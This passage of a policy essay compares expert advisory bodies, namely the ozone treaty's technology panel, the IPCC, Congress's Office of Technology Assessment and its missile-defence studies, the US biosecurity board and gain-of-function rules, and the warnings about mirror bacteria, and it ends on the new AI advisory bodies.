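Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, made the fullest case for the technology panel in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). Before 1987, governments had to rely on what chemical companies told them about substitutes, and the companies had reasons to be pessimistic. The panel's committees brought together engineers from rival producers and from the industries that used the chemicals. If a member exaggerated the difficulty, others knew enough to contradict them. Companies were willing to send good people because they learned about new methods and markets. Each round of controls made companies search harder for substitutes, the committees reported what the companies had found, and the parties tightened the controls again.

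The sequence from 1987 to 1992 fits this argument well, but several rival explanations are possible. One is that only a few companies made CFCs, so governments had few to persuade. The largest, the American company DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. It supported international limits in 1986 and announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont could hope to profit from selling substitutes, and a global rule would also bind its foreign competitors. Its announcement came days after a scientific review found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and more than a year before the technology panel's first report. The panel therefore cannot have caused DuPont's change of mind, although the atmospheric science may have.

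DuPont's interests explain less about what happened next. Much of the old demand for CFCs went to methods that used no DuPont product, and the company's business strategy does not explain how electronics firms learned to stop washing circuit boards or how fire engineers learned to stop testing with halon.

Trade rules gave countries another reason to cooperate, since the treaty restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. In November 2025 the parties also suspended North Korea's right to trade in one group of chemicals, the first such suspension under the treaty. The threat of losing trade helps explain why countries joined and complied, but not why they kept shortening the deadlines.

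The most serious rival explanation for the treaty's success is that the substitutes were cheap. Parson's best reply is that nobody knew this in 1987, and that the committees helped companies discover it. But under the same treaty, with the same kind of panel, countries acted quickly on halons and slowly on methyl bromide, and the treaty still does not control nitrous oxide, which also destroys ozone. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed that the panels assess nitrous oxide, then withdrew the request so that countries could consult further. Bahrain and several other countries objected to any new commitment, partly because farming is a major source of the gas. The panels' work probably sped up the phase-out where industry could find a substitute and someone could profit from it, but it has had much less effect where farmers would bear the cost.

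### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which people often cite as a model for the UN's newer scientific panel on AI, divides its work similarly, with separate working groups assessing climate science, the effects of warming and ways to limit it since its creation in 1988. Their warnings have become more precise and more alarming, without a matching fall in global emissions. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that countries emitted an estimated 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, too close to the 2024 figure to tell whether emissions had peaked. In November 2026, countries at the annual climate talks failed to agree on a proposed pact, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

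Most of this contrast comes from the economic importance of the industries involved, not from how the experts are organised. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and some national economies depend on selling them, whereas CFCs were a small part of the chemical business. Two differences in design may also matter. The IPCC's authors are mostly academics who review published research, so they seldom have the inside knowledge of a particular factory or process that Parson thought valuable. Governments also have more control over what the IPCC publishes and when. Their representatives approve the wording of its summaries, which gives the findings authority but also lets reluctant countries obstruct them.

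Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time to agree when the next IPCC reports should appear. News.at's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten* says that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and China, all large producers of fossil fuels, have tried to delay the reports, and that delegates have put off the decision to their next meeting, in March 2027. According to Gândul's *Următorul raport ONU despre încălzirea globală, în impas*, those countries and Kenya say they want more time so that researchers from poorer countries can take part properly. Other governments fear that the reports will come too late for the 2028 review of national climate efforts. The Montreal Protocol's parties have less room for such a dispute because Article 6 requires a review at least every four years.

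## The Office of Technology Assessment: advice to Congress without authority

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied new technologies for committees of the US Congress from 1974. Congress had no obligation to listen to it, whereas the Montreal Protocol obliges governments to consult their expert panels before they review its controls. The OTA could not approve or forbid anything, and it avoided even making recommendations. Members of both parties praised its work, but Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

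### Early warning

In the early 1960s members of Congress voted on huge technical programmes with little advice except from the agencies that wanted to run them. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees depended on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. Environmental Law Reporter (1974) traces the Office of Technology Assessment to a House subcommittee under Emilio Daddario, which wanted an early warning system for technology. Daddario's first bill, in March 1967, failed, but after more studies and hearings Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act of 1972.

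The Act required the office to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, whether physical, biological, economic, social or political. The office also had to compare ways of reaching the same goal and identify where more research would help. It could demand information from government departments.

Six senators and six representatives sat on the board that set the office's policies. Each party held half the seats regardless of which controlled Congress, and the chairmanship alternated between the House and Senate. The board or the chair of any congressional committee could request a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board.

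### Options instead of recommendations

The office had a permanent staff, limited by law to 143 from 1985, and hired many contractors. For a major study it appointed an advisory panel, which might include engineers, known critics, and representatives of companies and affected groups. Panel members commented on the work but did not have to endorse it, and the office took sole responsibility for the result. The members of the Kemeny Commission on Three Mile Island, by contrast, had to agree on their own findings. OTA could therefore use contributions from people who would never have signed the same report, but its staff decided whose comments to accept.

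Organised groups had a better chance of taking part than ordinary citizens. Fred Wood, who worked at the office, called public participation a bedrock principle but admitted that it took time and was not always balanced.

The staff set out options, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, because members of Congress disagreed about goals as well as facts. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that the National Academies usually look for a consensus on what Congress should do, whereas many members want a trustworthy account of their choices. The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* describes a 1980 case in which Congress considered making manufacturers put traceable markers in explosives. The office found that the markers could help the police but raised real concerns about safety and cost. Congress decided against requiring them, as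 the manufacturers wanted, but it did not have to rely on the manufacturers for the facts.

Richard Sclove reviewed the office's methods for the Wilson Center, a research institute, and thought this approach looked more objective than it was, because somebody still had to choose which effects and options to study. The National Academies made the same point about risk assessment in 1996.

### Missile defence: the 1985 study

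In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), looked for ways to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from space. OTA's first publication on it was a 1984 background paper by the physicist Ashton Carter. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reports in *Reassessing the Office of Technology* that the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper because of "numerous errors". Heritage also accused OTA's staff of bias and of revealing secrets. Three outside reviewers commended the paper and advised OTA not to withdraw it, but Heritage regarded them as unsympathetic to missile defence too.

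Two congressional committees had meanwhile asked for a fuller study. Its 21-member panel included weapons scientists, executives from Lockheed and Rockwell, retired generals, the former defence secretary Robert McNamara, the arms negotiator Gerard Smith and Marshall Shulman, a specialist on the Soviet Union. It also included both Richard Garwin, a physicist and prominent critic of SDI, and Colin Gray, a strategist who favoured missile defence. The Office of Technology Assessment said in *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) that it meant to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate.

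The Office of Technology Assessment found that existing technology could protect some American missile silos, especially if the United States also changed how it based its missiles. Protecting the population was much harder, because a few warheads could destroy a city. Such protection seemed impossible to the office if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it. The office could not say how well an affordable system would work, and it found no one with a plausible plan for moving both countries safely from relying on retaliation to relying on defence.

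The office also worried about crisis stability, meaning how strongly a crisis would tempt either side to attack first. Suppose each country has 5,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 1,000. A country that waits for a full attack will be hit by 4,000 warheads. But if it strikes first and destroys four-fifths of its rival's weapons, its defence can stop all 1,000 that remain. A defence that is nearly useless against a full attack can therefore make a first strike look attractive. An engineer could build such a defence without considering this effect, which a nuclear strategist would think of immediately.

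The office offered Congress five research programmes. They ranged from deploying existing technology quickly to slower research that would raise no doubts about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The office did not choose among them, but it came close to a recommendation when it said "it would be prudent" to avoid giving the Soviet Union reasons to be the first to build defences beyond the treaty's limits.

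### The 1988 study and the software problem

Congress then passed a law ordering a second study, on whether SDI was feasible, whether it could survive an attack and whether anyone could write its software. The study's panel had 18 members, nearly all of them scientists, engineers or executives with technical backgrounds. One was David Parnas, a computer scientist who had resigned from an SDI advisory panel because he thought nobody could ever trust the software. Another, O'Dean Judd, had become SDI's chief scientist by the time the study appeared. The staff held a workshop on likely Soviet responses with analysts from the CIA and the State Department.

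SDI's managers now proposed to start with thousands of interceptors on the ground and hundreds of satellites carrying small rockets. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) estimated that, on optimistic assumptions, this first phase might be ready between 1995 and 2000. It might destroy anything from a few Soviet warheads to "a modest fraction" of them.

The office gave a fair explanation of why even a partial defence might be useful. In its example, 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets, one at each of 500 targets and three at each of the other 500. The defender has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it fires them at random, it stops half the warheads and saves about 312 targets, because a target facing three warheads survives only one time in eight. If it defends the lightly attacked targets first, it saves 500 with its first 500 interceptors and another 166 with the rest.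 That more than doubles the number saved, but it works only if sensors can tell warheads from decoys. The Soviet Union could also counter it by building warheads that change course.

In its best-known finding, which concerned software, the office judged that there was a significant probability that the missile shield would "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time anyone used it in a war. It defined such a failure as losing at least 90 per cent of the system's performance. Large programs, such as those that ran the telephone network, had become dependable only after years of use had exposed their faults. Nobody could put a missile shield through such use before a nuclear war, or reproduce all the tricks an attacker might try.

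SDI officials replied that the armed forces had deployed other weapons, such as the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis air defences, without testing the complete systems. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* proposed dividing control among many smaller, simpler programs. That would make the software easier to write and limit the damage from a single fault, but it would not provide a realistic test of how the parts worked together under attack.

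The office also found that SDI and its contractors had not seriously studied what would happen if both superpowers had similar defences in space. Each might then gain a great deal by attacking the other's satellites first. This is the clearest example in either study of outsiders noticing a danger the technical programme had neglected. But Congress deserves some of the credit, because it had specifically asked about an attacker with comparable technology in the law that ordered the study.

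### The Pentagon's reply

The office delivered a classified version of its report in August 1987, then spent months negotiating with the Defense Department over what the public could read. SDI's managers helped to revise the text, but the department refused to release the last three chapters, which dealt with ways to defeat the system. The office protested that the chapters would tell potential enemies nothing new and that withholding them "stifles rational public debate". It printed the chapters' tables of contents and summarised their conclusions.

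The software finding reached the press in April 1988, before the official release. The Los Angeles Times headline, *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*, overstated the finding. That year Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on SDI "both pernicious and distorted".

The office's main judgements look sound, but the most famous one was never tested. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and the United States never built the system, so nobody knows whether its software would have failed. The two countries had agreed that year to cut their long-range nuclear forces without first building national shields. This supports the critics of SDI who wanted arms control to come first, although SDI's supporters could answer that the threat of a shield helped persuade the Soviet Union to negotiate. In 2025 President Trump revived plans for interceptors in space. Computers and software tools have improved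 greatly since 1988, but it is still difficult to rehearse a nuclear attack.

### How much influence it had

The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Its subjects ranged from acid rain to gene therapy, the latter studied in 1984. Its budget grew from $2 million in the 1974 fiscal year to $21.3 million in 1995, or about fourfold after inflation.

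In a 1990 survey that The New Republic cites, half the congressional staff who responded called the office very useful and none called it useless. A 1993 study by two think tanks, one conservative and one more liberal, found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible. Neither result shows that the office changed a decision. The best evidence that it did is its study of lie detectors, which the Reagan administration wanted to use more widely in 1983 to find people who leaked secrets. The office found that the machines could detect stress but could not reliably determine whether lying had caused it. Congress temporarily blocked the plan, and later drew on the findings when it restricted lie detector tests by private employers.

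The effect of the missile defence studies is harder to trace. Congress gave SDI less money than the program asked for, but had begun doing so before either study appeared.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans took control of both houses in January 1995 and wanted to shrink the government, beginning with Congress itself. Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, told the House, "I admit OTA has done a good job," but he argued that other bodies could do its work. He named the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions; the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government; and the National Academies.

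Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors, not scientists, and that the Research Service was already busy. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving the office into the Research Service with 50 fewer jobs and about a third less money. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would harm the Research Service, and the transfer never took place. Congress gave the office $3.6 million to close down.

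The complaint about speed had some force. A full study could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that many studies had arrived after Congress had already decided. Defenders pointed out that the staff also provided briefings, testimony and short papers. Some early critics had even objected that the office produced too many short analyses. Long studies could also be useful years later. In November 2001, after anthrax letters had killed several people, members of Congress turned to the office's 1993 report on weapons of mass destruction.

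Accusations of bias predated SDI. In 1977 Representative Marjorie Holt, a Republican, resigned from the board, complaining about Senator Edward Kennedy. Critics later accused the office of echoing his views. The board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, but the suspicion persisted, partly because Democrats controlled the House until the office's last year and therefore chaired all House committees. Even the Heritage paper of 1984, however, praised the office's quality controls. It is unclear how much the dispute over missile defence contributed to the office's closure, since Packard argued for closing it on grounds of cost and duplication.

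Lack of authority cannot fully explain the closure either, because the Research Service and GAO survived without the power to make Congress's decisions. The Research Service helps any member who asks, and GAO can point to money its audits have saved. OTA mainly served committee chairs, so most members would not have missed it. Closing it also left no legal gap, because Congress could go on passing laws about technology without it. If Parliament abolished Britain's embryo authority, by contrast, it would have to decide who could license embryo research.

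### What replaced it

Congress at first asked the National Academies for more studies, but soon returned to its earlier level of requests. In 2002 GAO (renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004) tried a technology assessment of its own, on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. It consulted 35 outside experts on how the methods worked and how they would affect privacy. By the end of 2019 GAO had published only 16 such assessments.

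In 2019 GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff and plans for up to 140. In a report to Congress that October, the National Academy of Public Administration, a separate body from the National Academies, said that Congress was becoming less able to use such advice. Committee staff fell by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015, and hearings fell by 63 per cent between the Congress that began in 1979 and the one that began in 2015. OTA's closure cannot explain all of these declines, since the figures start long before it, but they suggest that fewer people might have time to read a new office's work.

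The Academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Research Service and creating a small office under a congressional science adviser. Its panel did not assess whether to revive OTA, because Congress had declined to revive it for so long. Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat who supports a revival, noted in testimony that Congress had given the existing agencies more money but had not created the advisory office (Takano, 2024).

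GAO's team is part of a much larger agency, which gives it some protection but also exposes it to disputes unrelated to technology. In June 2025 a House subcommittee voted to cut GAO's budget by 48 per cent. Democrats blamed the White House's anger over GAO's investigations into whether the administration could withhold money that Congress had approved. In MeriTalk's *GAO Chief*, Gene Dodaro, then GAO's head, said that the agency had tripled its science and technology capacity since 2019 and issued 32 technology assessments, and that the cut would reverse this progress.

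GAO avoided the cut, but *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures* (FedScoop, March 2026) reported that the agency had lost almost 200 employees. *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (Noury, 2026) reports that Russ Vought, the president's budget director, has said GAO "shouldn't exist".

### The 2026 revival bill

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a board. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million, less than a fifth of the 1995 budget adjusted for inflation, but the final law left the money out. Takano has proposed several bills to revive the office since then. The latest, introduced on 29 October 2026, has four co-sponsors, including the California Republican Jay Obernolte. They argue that Congress needs independent advice on artificial intelligence, fusion energy and biotechnology.

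MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes changes that address most of the old complaints. Any member could ask for technical help without the board's approval and would get a reply within 14 days, so the office would serve many more members than just committee chairs. The board would try to balance full assessments between the parties' requests and would publish the figures in a yearly report from the director. But quick replies could take staff away from the long studies that gave the old office its reputation, especially if the new one is small.

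The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but they have not agreed on how to handle AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI committee because it would intrude on their jurisdiction. An advisory office would threaten them less, but it would still need funding every year. The bill does not specify any funding, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*.

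## Dangerous pathogen research: the US biosecurity advisory board

The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004 to advise on biological research that somebody could misuse to cause an epidemic. Like the Office of Technology Assessment, it can only give advice. On paper, it has one of the broadest mixes of expertise of any body of its kind, with room for virologists, lawyers and intelligence specialists. But the government appoints its members, calls its meetings and approves its agendas, so officials largely decide which questions it considers and when.

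### Why the government wanted a board

After the anthrax letters of 2001, a National Research Council committee led by the biologist Gerald Fink considered how to keep published research from helping a future attacker without stopping the research. Biologists call such work dual-use because the same result can help a doctor or a terrorist. Fink's committee listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved extra review and proposed a national advisory board. The board first met in June 2005.

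NIH's web page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* sets out the board's charter. The health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members, who together must have expertise in biology, infectious diseases, public health, ethics and national security. The charter also suggests 21 other fields and perspectives, including microbiology, epidemiology, veterinary medicine, plant health, law, law enforcement, intelligence, export controls and scientific publishing. Officials from at least eight departments and offices, including the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, attend without a vote.

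The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 left deliberate misuse out of their discussion. A board with room for detectives and intelligence analysts was unlikely to do the same, but its mandate also required it to consider misuse, so its membership doesn't fully explain why it did.

### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily among mammals. That year two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found that altered forms of the virus could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to estimate how flu will spread among people.

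In late 2011 the board advised the teams to publish their main findings, so that health officials would know H5N1 could cause a pandemic, but to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. According to *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012), an article in *mBio*, the members had heard from experts on influenza and public health and judged that the possible harm outweighed the benefits.

This advice had a practical weakness because some scientists and health officials would need the missing details, and the government had no workable way to share them with only those people. The following March, the board was still asking for a way to do this and noted that many of the obstacles were legal.

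### The reversal

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together a group of mostly flu specialists, who favoured publishing both papers in full. Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised their manuscripts, and the US health department asked the board to review them again. The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March. Its members questioned both authors, heard from health officials, journal editors and security experts, and received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific corrections.

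NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought that neither paper would enable misuse in the near future, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. New evidence about H5N1 in the wild suggested that health officials could use the findings to watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines. The majority also feared that other countries would stop sharing information if the United States appeared to withhold research that could protect them.

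The six dissenters agreed that cooperation mattered but thought Fouchier's paper could soon enable misuse. They believed that his viruses spread through the air and were about as harmful as the natural strain. They also doubted the paper's benefits. Wild viruses might evolve along a different path, so looking for the laboratory mutations could distract health officials from more important ones. The dissenters also thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

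The members had read the same manuscript and questioned the same author, yet they disagreed about how dangerous the virus was. Tests on ferrets could only partly answer that question, and testing the virus on people would have been unethical, so the question was close to what Weinberg called trans-scientific. The members also had to judge how much risk to accept for better surveillance.

New information explains at least part of the reversal. The board's mix of expertise can't explain it, because the mix was much the same at both decisions. The board ended up close to the position that a much narrower group of flu specialists had taken in February. Members from other fields may have improved the argument, especially about misuse, but they made little difference to the final advice on what to publish.

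NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* records that the health secretary accepted the board's recommendations in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. No known attack has drawn on either paper, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because the dissenters had argued only that misuse would become possible.

### Was the meeting tilted?

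Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. After the meeting he sent NIH a six-page letter of complaint, which someone leaked to *Nature*. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* quotes his accusation that NIH had "designed" the agenda and choice of speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought the speakers had given a one-sided account of the risks and benefits, and that officials cared more about getting the government out of an awkward position than about weighing the evidence.

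Amy Patterson, the NIH official Osterholm had written to, rejected the charge point by point. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports her reply that he had misunderstood some facts and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance. Osterholm directs CIDRAP, the research centre that published both articles, though it also reported Patterson's side.

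Nobody has shown that a different list of speakers would have changed the vote. The board did hear from security experts, and a third of the voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. But NIH had paid for both studies and its staff arranged the meeting, so the agency was helping to organise a review of its own decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest in its 1972 hearings on reactor cooling. Whether or not Osterholm was right, a board that could choose its own speakers would have been less open to suspicion of bias.

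### Asked too late

By the time the board saw the bird flu papers, the viruses already existed and the only question left was how much to publish. The members acknowledged this problem in their 2012 findings, writing that funders and institutions should identify concerns about such research early in a project, and certainly before a manuscript is ready.

On 29 March 2012, the day the board's second meeting opened, the government issued a policy that told agencies to look for dual-use risks in the research they funded on H5N1 and other listed pathogens. A second policy in 2014 required universities to review such work too. These policies addressed the timing of reviews but gave the board no power over individual projects.

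The board also had little control over its meetings or membership. The official list shows no meeting between November 2012 and October 2014, although it omits the closed session of March 2012 and so may be incomplete. During that gap, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on NIH's campus. Begley and Morgan (2014) reported for Reuters that the board's executive director dismissed 11 of its 23 members by email on a Sunday night in July 2014. Two of those dismissed said they had received no warning. The dismissals came during the worst American biosafety crisis in years, although some turnover was reasonable because members serve limited terms.

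### From a pause to a ban

In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals by the respiratory route. The White House asked the board to recommend how officials should judge proposals for such research.

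In May 2016, the board advised that only a small part of this research needed extra review. The White House issued guidance along these lines in January 2017. That December, the health department adopted a review framework based on the guidance and lifted the pause. Under the framework, a group of federal officials examined risky proposals in private before the department decided whether to fund them. This review came much earlier in a project than the bird flu review had. However, the group reviewed only a few projects, and outsiders could not easily tell how well the process worked.

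The covid-19 pandemic made the subject much more political, because many people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. The board had met in January 2020 to begin reviewing the existing rules, but its next listed meeting was not until February 2022. In March 2023 it recommended much wider oversight. The 2017 framework applied mainly to pathogens that could already cause a pandemic, and the board wanted to include any pathogen that research might make capable of causing one. It also wanted to remove exemptions for vaccine development and surveillance.

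This time the advice had a visible effect. In May 2024 the government announced a new policy that joined the dual-use and pandemic rules into one system. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Department of Health and Human Services Names Rachel Levinson as Chair* (2025) says that the board's report informed the policy. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days.

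The replacement took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for research that could cause serious harm to society by producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, weakening the protection that vaccines or drugs provide, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules may lose federal funding for up to five years.

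Research that only might produce one of the seven outcomes can still be funded, but only after a new national review body examines it and confirms that it falls outside the ban. The policy calls for members with expertise in microbiology, medicine, cybersecurity, ethics, law enforcement, national security and several other fields. They will make recommendations to the funding agencies, normally within 90 days. The new body is formally advisory, but it will have a more useful role than the old board had in 2011 because it will see each proposal before the work begins.

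The national body's weak point is that specialists will do most of the sorting before anyone with a different background sees a proposal. A scientist must first decide whether a project might qualify, and a local committee of at least five life scientists then helps to assess it. The policy encourages but does not require institutions to add local community members to these committees. Funding agencies are supposed to catch cases that scientists miss, and the national body may audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared safe. The agencies that fund the research will also set up the supposedly independent body that reviews it.

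Opinion on the policy is divided. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues that the United States should invest in safer laboratories instead of risking a ban on work that helps detect and treat disease. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of such research, welcomes the flexibility, arguing that no list could cover everything biologists might do, so somebody has to judge the unclear cases.

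Both sides have a point about the wording. The old rules relied partly on lists of pathogens, which made them easy to follow but meant they could become outdated as research advanced. The new rules depend on whether experts would expect a harmful result with "non-trivial likelihood", and the 12-to-6 vote of 2012 shows how much experts can disagree about that.

### What exists in late 2026

The new policy replaces the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, but it is not yet fully in effect. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the national review body and until 17 November to send guidance to research institutions. They have until mid-January 2027 to finish implementing the policy. The suspension Trump ordered in 2025, which also covers research that might fall under the ban, continues until both the guidance and the review system are in place.

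The policy applies mainly to federally funded work. Institutions that take federal money must also report risky projects that others pay for, but a company with no federal funding can legally continue such projects. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the government says it needs further legislation to stop dangerous research at all American organisations.

The biosecurity board still exists in law, but little of it remains. At the start of September 2026, NIH listed five voting members out of a possible 25, none of them identified as a lawyer or an ethicist. The last listed meeting was in November 2024. The board's NIH page still showed a charter filed in April 2024, which was due to lapse after two years unless the government renewed it. That charter budgeted about $147,000 a year to run the board, excluding staff costs, plus a fifth of one employee's time.

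At the 2024 meeting, officials gave the board the new task of recommending how to limit the risk that AI models and other software could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. It asks the White House science office to convene a group of officials to monitor this research. The subject has therefore moved largely from outside experts to government officials.

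Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook*, by a consumer group that strongly opposes the administration's changes, found that the health department ended 75 of its 273 advisory committees in 2025. The biosecurity board survived, but the successor to NIH's recombinant DNA committee did not. In August 2026 NIH also proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a draft policy that would cover all biological hazards, reduce paperwork for low-risk research and give local biosafety committees a stronger role.

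### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses only one form of most of them. Natural proteins, for example, are made almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. Chemists can make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell built entirely from mirror-image molecules, and nobody has made one.

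In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria. Some had hoped to build them, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had received federal money for that work. Others were immunologists, ecologists and specialists in plant disease. The group wrote that its members had at first doubted that mirror bacteria would pose a major danger, but became deeply worried as they studied the question together.

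Their argument drew on several fields. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium. Many of the viruses and predators that limit natural bacteria would also be unable to attack it. Mirror bacteria would struggle to use much of the food around them, but they might still grow on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. A synthetic biologist could work on the cell for years without having to think about immunity, predators or nutrients.

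The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would need large investments. It asked funders not to support attempts to make one, but did not oppose work on mirror-image molecules. In 2025 bioethics advisers to UNESCO recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. The American policy of July 2026 went further in one respect, because a footnote lists the creation of mirror organisms among the dangerous research that federal agencies may not fund. Wain-Hobson called this "excellent".

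Some scientists disagreed. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, thought the danger too distant to justify a ban. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued against stopping such molecular work. The line between this work and making a mirror cell may become harder to defend as chemists make larger and more complex mirror molecules, since some of the same tools could help build a mirror cell. The risk is also uncertain because there is no safe way to test how a mirror bacterium would behave in the wild, since someone would first have to make one.

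The mirror bacteria group is better evidence for mixing expertise than the bird flu decisions are. Its members say they changed their minds while working together, and their advice came before anyone had made a mirror cell or had a paper on one to publish. By contrast, the first American rules on recombinant DNA suffered from a lack of advice from experts on infection. But the mirror biologists had less to give up than Fouchier and Kawaoka, who had finished their experiments. Few laboratories were trying to build a mirror cell and no company depended on one, so funders could agree to a ban without losing much.

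## Artificial intelligence: the mixed bodies built since 2023

AI is much harder to restrain than research on mirror bacteria. By 2026 more than a billion people were using chatbots every week, and companies were competing to build more powerful models. Since 2023 governments have opened institutes to test these models, and the UN has appointed a scientific panel of 40 members. Two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. All these bodies are new, and people still disagree about what their members need to know.

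### Too many technologists or too few?

In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, an essay for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, Mittelsteadt (2023) argued that American officials had handed AI policy to technologists. Twenty-two of the 26 members of the White House's AI advisory committee were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. An earlier commission on AI and national security consisted entirely of computer scientists, industry insiders and officials from technical agencies.

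Mittelsteadt's main example is a task force that Congress ordered in 2020 to plan a shared pool of computing power and data for AI researchers. Congress required the task force's 12 leaders to be technical experts. But the case for the pool depended on whether the cost of computing kept people outside the big companies from doing useful work, which is a question of economics. The task force's 104-page final report contained two paragraphs on that problem and a detailed plan for running the pool. Mittelsteadt thought market research showed that computing costs were seldom a serious barrier. That claim looks doubtful for the most advanced models, which only a handful of organisations can afford to train. Even so, the task force should have examined the problem more closely before it designed a solution.

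Oduro and Kneese make a similar case from a different political direction in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, written in 2024 for Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects. They wanted the US government to hire social scientists and humanities scholars for AI work without also requiring technical skills. They cite official investigations of two crashes involving self-driving cars. The cars had suitable safety features, but the human operators rarely used them or hesitated to. The accident at Three Mile Island followed a similar pattern.

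These examples show what a purely technical review can miss. Oduro and Kneese also say that early research has found significantly better results when developers take social factors into account. They support this with a theoretical essay and two books about particular technologies, none of which is a controlled comparison.

Others think the more urgent problem is that governments have too few technical staff. Mittelsteadt accepts that the shortage is real, citing a survey in which 87 per cent of American government leaders said their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources. Half of the agencies said earlier attempts to introduce AI had failed for lack of expertise. In 2026 the UN's panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, could not assess the most capable models for themselves.

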